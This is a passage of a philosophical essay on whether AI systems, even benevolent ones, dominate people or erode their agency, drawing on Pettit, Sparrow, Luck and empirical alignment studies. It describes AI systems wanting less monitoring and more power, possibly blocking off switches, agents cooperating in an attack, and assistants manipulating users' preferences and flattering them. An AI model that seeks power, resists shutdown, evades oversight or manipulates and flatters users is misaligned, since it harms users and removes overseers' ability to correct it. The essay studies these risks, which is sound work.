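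In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives an example from the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared at the same time that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists complained that they still had a master, even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, penalising it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. An AI system that advises people could therefore interfere with them without using force.

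Defenders of freedom as non-interference can explain part of what is wrong with having a master. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Ian Carter, who says that people under domination are less free because they are more likely to suffer interference. Suppose a police force that answers to voters wrongly interferes with one person in a thousand each year, while a benevolent AI that nobody can control would wrongly interfere with one in a million. If only the probability matters, people are freer under the AI. Pettit agrees that the probability matters, but thinks being under another's power is a separate ground for complaint, however unlikely interference is. Anyone who would rather live under the AI must either reject Pettit's view or think that safety is worth some loss of freedom.

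For Pettit, domination requires an existing agent that could interfere if it wanted to. The mere possibility that such an agent might come to exist is not enough, so a superintelligence that nobody has built does not dominate anyone. Your neighbours could conceivably band together against you, and if that possibility counted as domination, everyone would always be dominated and complaining about it would be pointless.

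### When power is arbitrary

Power amounts to domination only if it is arbitrary. Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked, so even a wise and generous decision can be arbitrary. In his 1997 definition, which Sparrow quotes, a powerful agent's choice is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge them. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes a later passage in which Pettit describes the problem as interference that the person affected does not control.

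The two definitions usually agree, but not always. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife Nora under the law and customs of the time. If he always acted in her interests, whether his power was arbitrary would depend on why.

| Why Torvald follows Nora's interests | If arbitrary means "not forced to track her interests" | If arbitrary means "not under her control" |
|---|---|---|
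| He loves her | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| His father would disinherit him if he crossed her | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| She could take him to court or divorce him | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary |

In the second row, Nora is safe from Torvald only as long as his father takes her side. Pettit would probably never have been satisfied with this. Even in 1997 he thought that people's ability to contest decisions that do not follow their interests is what keeps power from being arbitrary. The second row still matters for AI because a developer might build a system that has to follow people's interests but that they cannot control.

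### Sparrow's argument

Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow's argument is about that case. The last steps of the argument, as presented here, roughly follow Luck's reconstruction.

1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in her choices at will, even if it never does.
2. Anyone under domination is to that extent unfree.
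3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices, and they could not stop it.
4. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it could do if it wanted to.
5. So even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people and make them unfree.
6. People should want to be free.
7. So they should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still dominate people even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it. In Sparrow's view, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must listen to the people they govern, and those people must be able to stop rulers who fail to persuade them, by overthrowing them as a last resort. If nobody can stop an AI, consulting everyone meets only the first requirement.

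The third premise is an assumption. Sparrow calls it an article of faith among people who write about superintelligence, and says he struggles to form an opinion on whether such a machine is coming. He addresses his argument to people who already believe it is and hope to make it friendly, and he thinks they should consider stopping the research instead.

Sparrow expects people under such an AI to try to please it, as dogs please their owners, and to find it harder to make plans, but the argument does not need either effect. An AI system could run two towns for fifty years, making the same decisions in each, with residents who are equally healthy, skilled and content and have the same choices. If only the first town's residents could replace the system by voting, then for Pettit only the second town is dominated, even if nobody there has noticed. Domination therefore differs from the loss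 of skills or choices that an assistant might cause. A man who forgets long division because he owns a calculator has lost a skill without being dominated.

### Luck's reply

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but doubts that this would be so bad. Luck first compares the AI to a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and who may never have intervened in the world. Sparrow's points all seem to apply to this God too. God's goodness is not a check that people control. God might consult them, but they could not overthrow God if they disagreed. They also could not pass what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Luck therefore argues that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God does not exist.

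People who find that conclusion unwelcome have to reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests the sixth. Luck supports this by describing two futures in which a friendly AI makes humanity rich and decadent, and frightened humans decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although the AI dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", or as free as they can be while something could still interfere when interference is right.

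Luck finds support for this in ordinary parenting. Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's choices, because removing it entirely would sacrifice the care and intimacy that children need. The right kind of dominator would also count lost freedom as a harm. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly. Luck doesn't claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good overall, and is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of dominator.

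Anyone who gives this reply concedes most of Sparrow's argument, because they accept that people would be unfree and argue that the loss might be worth it. Sparrow also allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. The alien example shows that something should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but not that its power has to be unchecked, since a court that answered to both humans and aliens could also have stopped the attack. Parents' power is limited too, because children grow up and the authorities can take them away from abusive parents. The comparison with God is an even weaker guide to what people should build, because God is good by definition and engineers would have to find out whether their machine was good.

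Luck's defence also does not fit an interest-tracking system very well. The AI in the second future protects aliens from attack by its own users. Those users might accept, even after informed reflection, that the attack would be good for them, and a system that served only their endorsed interests would then help them carry it out. Luck defends an AI that does what is right, which is a different system and harder to build.

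### An AI that cannot act against people

Sparrow says that people would stay free only if the AI could not act against their interests. An AI might lack the means to do so. For example, a scheduling assistant that can only propose meetings cannot take over anyone's life, whatever its goals. Limiting an AI in this way prevents domination, but it rules out the kind of AI Sparrow is discussing.

Or the AI might be able to harm people but unable to want to. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican intuitions. He thinks that an AI guaranteed never to turn against people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. A design that made it impossible for the AI to want this might avoid the problem, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such limits would be an agent. Luck has a good answer to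 the last point. A decent person cannot genuinely want to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes from this that she is not an agent.

Whether fixed desires would remove the domination depends on what "arbitrary" means. If power is arbitrary only when nothing forces it to track people's interests, the AI does not dominate anyone, because its design forces it to do so. If power is also arbitrary when people don't control whatever constrains it, they are in Nora's position in the second row of the table, with the developer in place of Torvald's father.

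Sparrow also warns that making an AI's motives permanent could lock in a mistaken idea of what is good for people. A system designed to follow the interests people endorse, even as these change, would avoid part of this problem. But it would still need a method for working out what people would accept on reflection. If that method was wrong and nobody could alter it, people would be stuck with the mistake.

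### An AI bound by institutions

Republicans do not want to abolish the state, although it is far more powerful than any citizen. Pettit thinks citizens can avoid domination by sharing control of it through elections, independent courts, laws that treat like cases alike, and rights to protest and to challenge decisions. His test is whether people who lose out have good reason to think it was just tough luck. If the government builds a prison near your home, the system should give you reason to believe it would have done so even if no official had anything against you. Officials' promises to behave well do not pass this test, because the constraints have to bind them whether they like it or not.

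People might try to bind an AI in the same way. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a favourable case, in which a single superintelligent system at least tries to carry out a limited mandate. Governments have to renew its authority regularly, and human institutions have the legal power to suspend or dissolve it. Rost thinks it would still dominate people, because a legal power to override it is not enough if nobody can use that power in practice.

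Legislators can check a central bank's power by comparing inflation with the target, questioning the bankers and replacing them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work, so legislators can replace the leaders of a secretive bank. But each check requires legislators who can judge how well the bank is doing. Rost argues that if an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, the checks would all weaken together.

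The system's job would also tend to grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it had done the first ones well, or it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards.

Rost treats the capability gap as the source of domination, and concludes that the problem needs new theory rather than better institutions. This goes too far, because greater intelligence does not necessarily bring greater power. Guards can hold a brilliant prisoner without understanding his ideas, as long as they can keep the door locked. Whether people could contain a superintelligence in a similar way is an open technical question, and Sparrow assumes in the third premise that they could not. Institutions can still prevent domination by systems that people are able to test, limit and replace.

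Rost also suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AI systems with different objectives that check one another. This would help only if the systems did not join forces. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a homeless man who enters a posh restaurant hoping to use the toilet. The diners have made no plan, but each can expect the others to help throw him out, so together they dominate him before anyone speaks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without anyone telling them to, although most were copies of one model. Systems from rival developers might find it harder to cooperate, but this is not guaranteed.

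### Whether a machine can dominate anyone

Most republican theorists think that only agents can dominate. Bad weather can ruin a farmer, but it does not dominate her. If an AI system is not an agent, Sparrow's first premise does not apply to it.

Pettit's own definition of an agent makes this hard to maintain. He defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. The definition does not mention consciousness or feelings. He adds that an agent can dominate someone only if it is aware of its power. A simple recommendation program probably fails this condition, but the systems in Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe would meet it because they make plans and understand what they could do with power over people.

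Niko Kolodny's rival theory gives more support to the denial. Kolodny thinks what people should object to is being another person's inferior, and that only individual human beings can be someone's superior in this sense. On his theory, a machine could not be anyone's superior, however powerful. But as Pettit points out, the theory also implies Torvald's goodwill would solve Nora's problem. People who think she would still have a complaint have a reason to prefer Pettit's account.

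People can dominate others through an AI even if the AI itself cannot dominate anyone. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses an AI system that refuses to gender an email draft because its training forbids it. Whether this is coercion depends on the circumstances, but if it is, the coercer is mainly the person or organisation that set the rule, and the AI is only the means. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Jonne Maas's dissertation, similarly argues that developers of medical AI dominate the people who depend on their systems. Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, however, argues that some AI systems themselves dominate citizens, because people increasingly need them to exercise basic liberties.

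The encyclopedia gives the example of warehouse workers whose hours and dismissals depend on an algorithm, usually without any way to contest its decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether the workers are dominated by the algorithm, the firm, or the economic system that leaves them no better job. The workers' complaint is much the same in each case, but they would have to take it to different people or institutions. If machines cannot dominate, the complaint disappears only when no person or organisation controls the machine. People would then be little better off, because they would be at the mercy of something like the weather.

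### What an off switch would change

An interest-tracking system serves the interests its user endorses, even as they change, as a kind master would. Whether it dominates her depends on what she could do if it stopped, and making it better at tracking her interests does not change what she could do. If two systems gave her identical help all her life, but she could correct or leave only one of them, the other would dominate her. Whether she would endorse freedom from domination as one of her interests is a separate question.

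To answer Sparrow, an off switch has to work even against a system that tries to disable it. A switch can also be reliable only because the system cooperates. An assistant built on Russell's principles lets people switch it off because it takes their attempt to do so as evidence of what they want, and most of the models in the shutdown experiments stopped when the instructions were clear enough. Such systems may be very safe, but if they could resist and simply don't, people still depend on their goodwill.

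| The off switch | What it does about domination |
|---|---|
| The AI could block it but chooses not to | Leaves the AI's power unchecked |
| It works whatever the AI wants, but only the developer can use it | Checks the AI, but leaves the user dependent on the developer |
| The user can use it, but could not manage without the AI | Gives her a check that she can seldom afford to use |
| The user can use it, can manage without the AI, and can find out what it is doing | Largely removes its domination of her |

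The last row requires good information, because a user who learns about a system's conduct mainly from the system itself could be misled into never using the switch. It also requires alternatives. Pettit lists divorce and strikes among the ways people can protect themselves, and both work better for people who have somewhere else to go. A worker with other job offers can get her employer to change a decision by threatening to leave, and a user who could easily change assistants would have the same kind of influence over a developer. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses Pettit's word "antipower" for this ability to exercise power in return over whoever governs one's life.

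A private switch can't do the same for an AI that runs a country's electricity grid or its courts. If one person held the switch, she could threaten everyone else with it. If a majority held it, they could keep the system running however badly it treated a minority. The minority would need further protection, such as an independent court that could force the system to change a decision even if both the system and the majority objected.

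## The case that these are proxy failures after all

Most people want to run their own lives and not live at somebody else's mercy. If they would still want this after informed reflection, then agency and freedom from domination are among their endorsed interests. An AI system that took either away would fail to serve those interests, however well it otherwise treated people, and defenders of the standard account could attribute the failure to another wrong proxy.

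### The argument for reduction

The argument is strongest as a dilemma. Suppose an assistant has left a woman less able to run her own life. If she would accept this on informed reflection, perhaps because of the time she gained, the assistant did what was good for her by her own standards, and nothing went wrong. If she would not, the assistant was following a proxy for her endorsed interests, such as her approval of each step at the time. In neither case did the assistant get her endorsed interests right and still fail her.

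The mathematics of proxies fits the second possibility well. Her approval at the time reflects convenience and enjoyment but may leave out her agency, and a system that maximises an incomplete objective tends to use up whatever the objective omits.

Some machine learning researchers describe similar failures this way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard changing the users as a form of cheating. They call it a specification problem because the designers cared how the system became accurate but measured only its accuracy. The drift that worries Mitelut and colleagues, in which an assistant makes its user easier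 to please, has the same structure.

She might endorse each step but not the combined result, so the answer depends on which she reflects on. Defenders can fairly insist that she reflect on the combined result, since an interest already counts as endorsed only if she is informed.

Republicans would reject the other half of the dilemma. On Pettit's view, a slave who thought hard about his position and accepted it would still be unfree. Defenders of the standard account can answer that a system serving such a person had the wrong target, his endorsed interests instead of his freedom. But if every harm shows that something was missing from the objective, no harm could ever count against the account. Even if this description is true of every case, it doesn't distinguish one cause of harm from another.

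### Why a kind system would hold on to power

Instrumental convergence may explain why Sparrow's kind master would keep its power, since even a benevolent system can usually do more good if it stays in charge. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) reports experiments that seem to support this. The researchers trained language models to follow one of three written constitutions. One described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, which pursues excellence with honesty, justice and self-respect. Another described a subordinate agent, which takes its goals from human authorities. The third was a general list of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant. In each case, the researchers had a model criticise and rewrite answers to fit the constitution, then trained on the rewritten answers.

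They then looked for attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as wanting less monitoring or more wealth and power. The virtuous models showed more of this as they received more training. The subordinate models showed the least, but people could more easily get them to help with ordinary crimes and misinformation, which the virtuous models were especially good at refusing.

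These results are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than they seem, because the virtuous constitution calls for autonomy, self-worth and dignity. A model that followed it might want independence for its own sake. Instrumental convergence predicts that a benevolent system would want independence as a means of doing good, even if it had never been taught to value independence. A constitution that prescribed benevolence without mentioning autonomy would be a better test.

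Instrumental convergence also explains only part of Sparrow's complaint. A legislature might put an AI system in charge of the electricity grid and then lose the expertise to take back control. The system would have unchecked power over everyone who uses electricity, even though it had never sought power or resisted anyone. Those people would be under domination even if the system had no reason to keep its power, though such a reason would make the problem harder to undo.

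### Which self decides

The dilemma assumes that the woman would reach a single answer on reflection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why she might reach several if an AI system can influence what she wants. In their example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

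Carroll and colleagues represent a person's changing judgement with a family of reward functions,

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where the system takes action a in state s and the world moves to state s′. The label θ stands for everything about the person that affects her evaluation, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best by every reward function that the person could come to have.

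Their simplest case is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates each conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates each at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, and being left alone counts as 0, then three conspiracy theories in a row score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by converting him than by leaving him alone. The original Bob would not want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he were to become a believer, whereas the converted Bob would always want to be shown them.

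We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate, so they aren't enough to justify saying that the converted Bob doesn't count. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. A child might hate her first piano lesson and love all the later ones, and few people would say that her later self doesn't count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose and find a serious drawback in each.

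| What the system aims at | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The reward at each moment, judged by the self of that moment | It may gain by making her easier to please |
| The whole course of events, judged by her final self | It has a free hand to influence her, since her earlier views do not count |
| The whole course of events, judged by her initial self | It may lock in her early views or make her later selves miserable |
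| The judgements of the selves she would have become without the system | It cannot help her to improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
| The reward at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The reward at the next step only | It is less capable, and may still influence her, for example with clickbait |
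| A single privileged standard | Somebody has to choose the standard |
| The best it can do without leaving any possible self worse off than if it did nothing | It may be able to do nothing at all |

An assistant that serves a person's initial self can keep encouraging them to do something they no longer want to do. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would not make him happy. The assistant encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his initial self would have wanted it to.

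Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and exactly how each action will change the person, so better measurement would not resolve the ambiguity. This is a serious problem for the reduction, because a proxy has to be a proxy for something. If there is no fact about whether the earlier or the later Alice should decide, it is unclear what a system that serves one of them has got wrong.

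Defenders can reply that endorsed interests do not belong to Alice at any particular moment, because informed reflection would take into account how the assistant had changed her. This is a privileged standard, so defenders have to argue for it. They get some help from a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, which is that their model cannot explicitly represent wishes about how one's own wishes change. Alice's request to ignore her future requests was partly a wish of this kind. If the earlier and later Alice would both object to an assistant that calmed her fears to make its own task easier, they agree about the influence even though they disagree about the food. But the later Alice might know exactly what the assistant did and still be grateful.

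*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) would not settle the matter by either Alice's preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and that an assistant should instead follow the normative ideal of a good assistant, under standards negotiated by everyone affected. A good human assistant would not talk an employer out of worrying about her health just to keep her satisfied. This argument supports the reduction to proxy failure because it treats preferences as a poor proxy for something more basic. But the target is then no longer just what Alice would endorse, because other people have a say in what a good assistant is.

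### An assistant that lags behind

An assistant that never tried to change its user could still hold her back by treating her as the person she used to be. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They represent a user's values, her assistant's picture of them and the values that would best suit her circumstances as points in a space. As her circumstances change, she moves towards the values that suit them. The assistant learns from her past, so its influence pulls her back towards what she used to value.

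If circumstances change at a steady speed v, she ends up a fixed distance behind them:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Here w is how quickly she adapts, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. With the default settings of v = 0.002, w = 0.05, and α = λ = 0.1, her lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant's pull.

She would have little reason to suspect this, because the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them is only v/λ, or 0.02. In the model, people rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them, and at this distance she would use it more than 99 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind the world around them.

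The formula supports reducing these cases to proxy failures. If the assistant updated ten times as quickly, her lag would fall to 0.044, only slightly more than if the assistant had no influence. Most of the harm comes from an out-of-date proxy, and a system that tracked her interests would by definition keep up with her.

The model is abstract, though, and it equates doing well with fitting one's surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. They propose an assistant that reduces its influence and learns faster when its user falls behind. To do this, it would need a standard other than her own views for which values suit her circumstances.

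### Options that people cannot grasp

Reflection may also give no answer when the options are beyond human understanding. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that people can't conceive of, so Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, as the ants understand them, and tells the story through the humans' memoirs.

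In one memoir, humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. They never develop science, so they can do nothing when a disease kills the colonies. In another, they have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters across much of the land, release them next to the colonies and kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is. Other humans are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot develop an antifungal treatment.

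The last memoir is closest to the idea of endorsed interests. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at accelerated speed. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is "even meaningful", because ants that could understand it would have to be different from actual ants. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would mostly reflect its own view of what is good for ants.

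The smoker's endorsed interests are easier to define, because he can understand what cigarettes do to his lungs and remain much the same person. If an option were as far beyond his understanding as spaceflight is beyond an ant's, a version of him that understood it might be too different from him for its opinion to be a guide to his interests.

Where people's endorsed interests are undefined, a system that chooses for them cannot be following a bad proxy for those interests, but critics also cannot say that it tracked those interests correctly and still failed. The republican complaint is less affected, because people would be subject to decisions they could not understand or contest, whatever their interests were.

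Conitzer adds that people might feel more comfortable leaving such choices to a superintelligence if there are moral facts for it to discover. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. But he thinks AI could be dangerous long before the gap between it and people is as wide as the gap between people and ants, and a person who hands over her finances or her difficult letters can understand what she is giving up.

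### Three tests

The dispute need not turn on how widely one uses the word "proxy". It is more useful to ask whether engineers who expected only proxy failures would miss anything. A distinct failure mode should pass three tests:

- **A different cause.** The harm can happen even if the system's objective leaves out nothing that its user would endorse.
- **Different warning signs.** Checks that compare the system's objective with what its user wants do not reveal the harm.
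- **A different remedy.** Correcting the objective does not end the harm.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, provide some support for a different cause. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires someone who can set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit the whole. Losing the ability to set goals is therefore a different failure from having a misaligned subsystem. A patient in a coma has lost control even if every machine in the hospital does exactly what he would want. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

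But they admit that their categories overlap. If circumstances change and part of a system keeps pursuing an old goal, one can call this either a failure to change goals or a case of misalignment. Their definition allows for a separate kind of failure, but whether a particular case counts as one depends on its details.

### Ten years of handing over decisions

Suppose a woman makes 100 kinds of decision, from what to eat to where to live. Each year she hands an assistant a fifth of the kinds she still makes herself, and she endorses each handover.

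| Year | Handed over that year | Still hers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 13 | 51 |
| 4 | 10 | 41 |
| 5 | 8 | 33 |
| 10 | 3 | 11 |

Every year she hands over the same share of the kinds of decision she still makes, so the number of new handovers falls and the process seems to be fading away. After ten years she makes about 11 kinds of decision.

Suppose that at the start she would have wanted to keep at least half of the 100 kinds of decision she made. Judged by what she wanted then, the assistant goes too far in the fourth year, when the number falls from 51 to 41. By the end, she may be perfectly happy and remember making all 100 as exhausting. An outside standard, such as her agency, depends less on how many kinds of decision she keeps than on which ones. She may have kept most of what matters if the remaining 11 include where she lives, whom she spends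 her life with and whether to replace the assistant, but she has not if they are mainly about food and films.

The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider allows only changes that leave every possible self at least as well off as if the assistant had done nothing. If every self from her first to her last would rather make 51 kinds of decision than 100, the assistant can accept handovers for three years. It would have to stop before the fourth if her first self would rather have no help than keep fewer than half of the 100.

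The same ten years can support four different complaints, depending on the details.

| What went wrong | Who objects | Different cause? | Different warning signs? | Different remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She approved each step but never the total | Her first self, and her last self once she sees the total | No | Only in part | No |
| She approves of the total but cannot take the decisions back | The outside standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
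| Everyone else delegated too, and the alternatives disappeared | Possibly all three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant's help changed what she approves of | Her first self but not her last | Disputed | Yes | In part |

Her complaint about the total describes a proxy failure. The assistant asked her each year about the next fifth and never about the ten years together. Satisfaction surveys after each handover wouldn't reveal the problem, but a yearly review of the whole arrangement would, and an objective that counted the total would fix it. It is still a proxy failure even if, as critics might reply, she has no exact limit in mind because nobody's freedom depends on whether she makes 50 kinds of decision or 49. An assistant that stopped anywhere near half would have served her well enough.

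A user may be unable to take back the decisions she has handed to an AI assistant even if the assistant's objective is faultless. She may have forgotten how to manage her money, and the developer may hold all her records. An audit would miss this, because it would find that the assistant's objective matched what she wanted. A better check would be for her to take back one kind of decision for a month and see whether she could cope. Making the assistant kinder would not change the developer's power over her. She needs records she can take elsewhere, other assistants she can switch to, and some skills of her own.

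Defenders can return to the dilemma here. If she would mind being stuck, a system that tracked her interests would have kept her alternatives open, so its objective must have left them out. Critics can answer that the system may have tried and failed, for example because a rival developer went bankrupt. If she doesn't mind, defenders will say that nothing has gone wrong, and republicans will say that she is still unfree. Defenders' better point is that the standard account is a theory of catastrophe, and power that nobody ever misuses may make her unfree without causing one. The republican complaint passes all three tests as an account of domination, but it does not by itself describe another route to disaster.

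The third complaint is a small version of gradual disempowerment. If most customers let assistants do their banking, her bank may close its branches and dismiss the staff who explained things. She might then be unable to take back her financial decisions even if she had kept her skills. This could happen even if her own assistant had a perfect objective, because it results from other people's choices. Defenders of the proxy account can reply that an objective covering everyone's interests would have included the branches. But each assistant serves its own user, so correcting any one of them would not keep a branch open. To do that, customers would need a law or an agreement among themselves.

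The two sides are most evenly matched when the assistant's help has changed what she approves of. If its training rewarded her approval over many years, defenders can plausibly blame the reward. But she might also have changed because she got used to help, without the assistant gaining anything, and then it is harder to say that pursuing a proxy caused the change. The warning signs are clearly different, because her answers now match what the assistant does, as in the trust trap. To detect the change, somebody would have to compare her answers with what she said ten years ago, or with the views of similar people who had no assistant.

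Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that the remedy need not be a better objective. In one, a learner played a repeated game in which cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a point in the next. The researchers had designed it to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated, and ordinary learners hardly ever did. They then added an outer process that repeatedly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. In a simulated news service, adding the same process made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic, so it shows only that the training method can amplify such changes.

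Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple games but did not work well in the news service. Defenders can point out that the researchers describe performance metrics as incomplete specifications, which suggests that the method compensates for a bad proxy. Critics can reply that the method leaves the proxy unchanged. Designers who want a better proxy still have to decide whether the woman's first self or her last self should judge it, and they cannot settle that by collecting more data about her preferences.

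## What has been measured in people who rely on AI assistants

Suppose an assistant served a woman's endorsed interests but still failed her by reducing her agency. She would accept that loss even after learning about it and spending time away from the assistant. If she regretted it on reflection, that would suggest the assistant had served a proxy for her interests instead.

If someone accepts a loss that comes from relying on an assistant, that alone would prove little, because the help might be worth the loss. Researchers would also have to find out whether she accepts it only because years of help have changed her standards. Existing studies mostly measure simpler things, such as whether people like an assistant, take its advice or do worse without it.

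### Approval and regret in real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it over about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might confirm false beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over decisions that ought to express the user's own values.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. These figures measure risk because a single conversation rarely shows what the person did next.

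Signs that people had already acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to complain that "it wasn't me". These are the clearest proxy failures in the study, because Claude gave people the message they asked for and they soon wished they had trusted their own judgement.

Another 0.048 per cent of conversations showed signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. This is also a proxy failure, because Claude was satisfying their wish for confirmation. Their continued approval does not make it a distinct failure, since they were too badly misinformed for that approval to count as endorsement.

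The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted distorted beliefs. Training a model on these ratings would therefore discourage the messages people regretted but encourage distorted beliefs.

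Anthropic's own training may be less crude than that. The researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. The rate of disempowering answers did not change much, which suggests that the reward model did little to encourage or discourage them in this test.

Less dramatic cases come closest to showing a distinct failure. Many users left messages, plans and decisions to Claude, accepted the results with a word like "perfect", and showed no regret. Their approval did not obviously depend on a false belief, and some of them might still approve after a month's thought. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether these people had lost any ability to manage without Claude. Some of the most dependent users kept returning even though they had said they meant to act independently, which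 suggests they did not endorse their dependence.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had voted in every case that the poster had behaved badly, but the models said the poster had not in 51 per cent of cases.

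Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either flattered them or did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again.

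People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually want an outside view, but the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Participants rated its advice more highly even though it was less useful, which is a proxy failure. Some of them may have been in the right, but they could not learn this from flattery.

One conversation can distort someone's judgement without making them dependent. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Most had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest, a control group, were not assigned an AI. By the end, people in the flattered group were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family. They spent no less time with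 others, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

People chose after three short exchanges with each version, before any effect on their friendships could appear, so this preference may not be endorsement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings about the consequences would change people's choices. Until someone runs that test, the result is undecided. If people still chose flattery when they knew what it did to their friendships, the result would become a candidate for a distinct failure.

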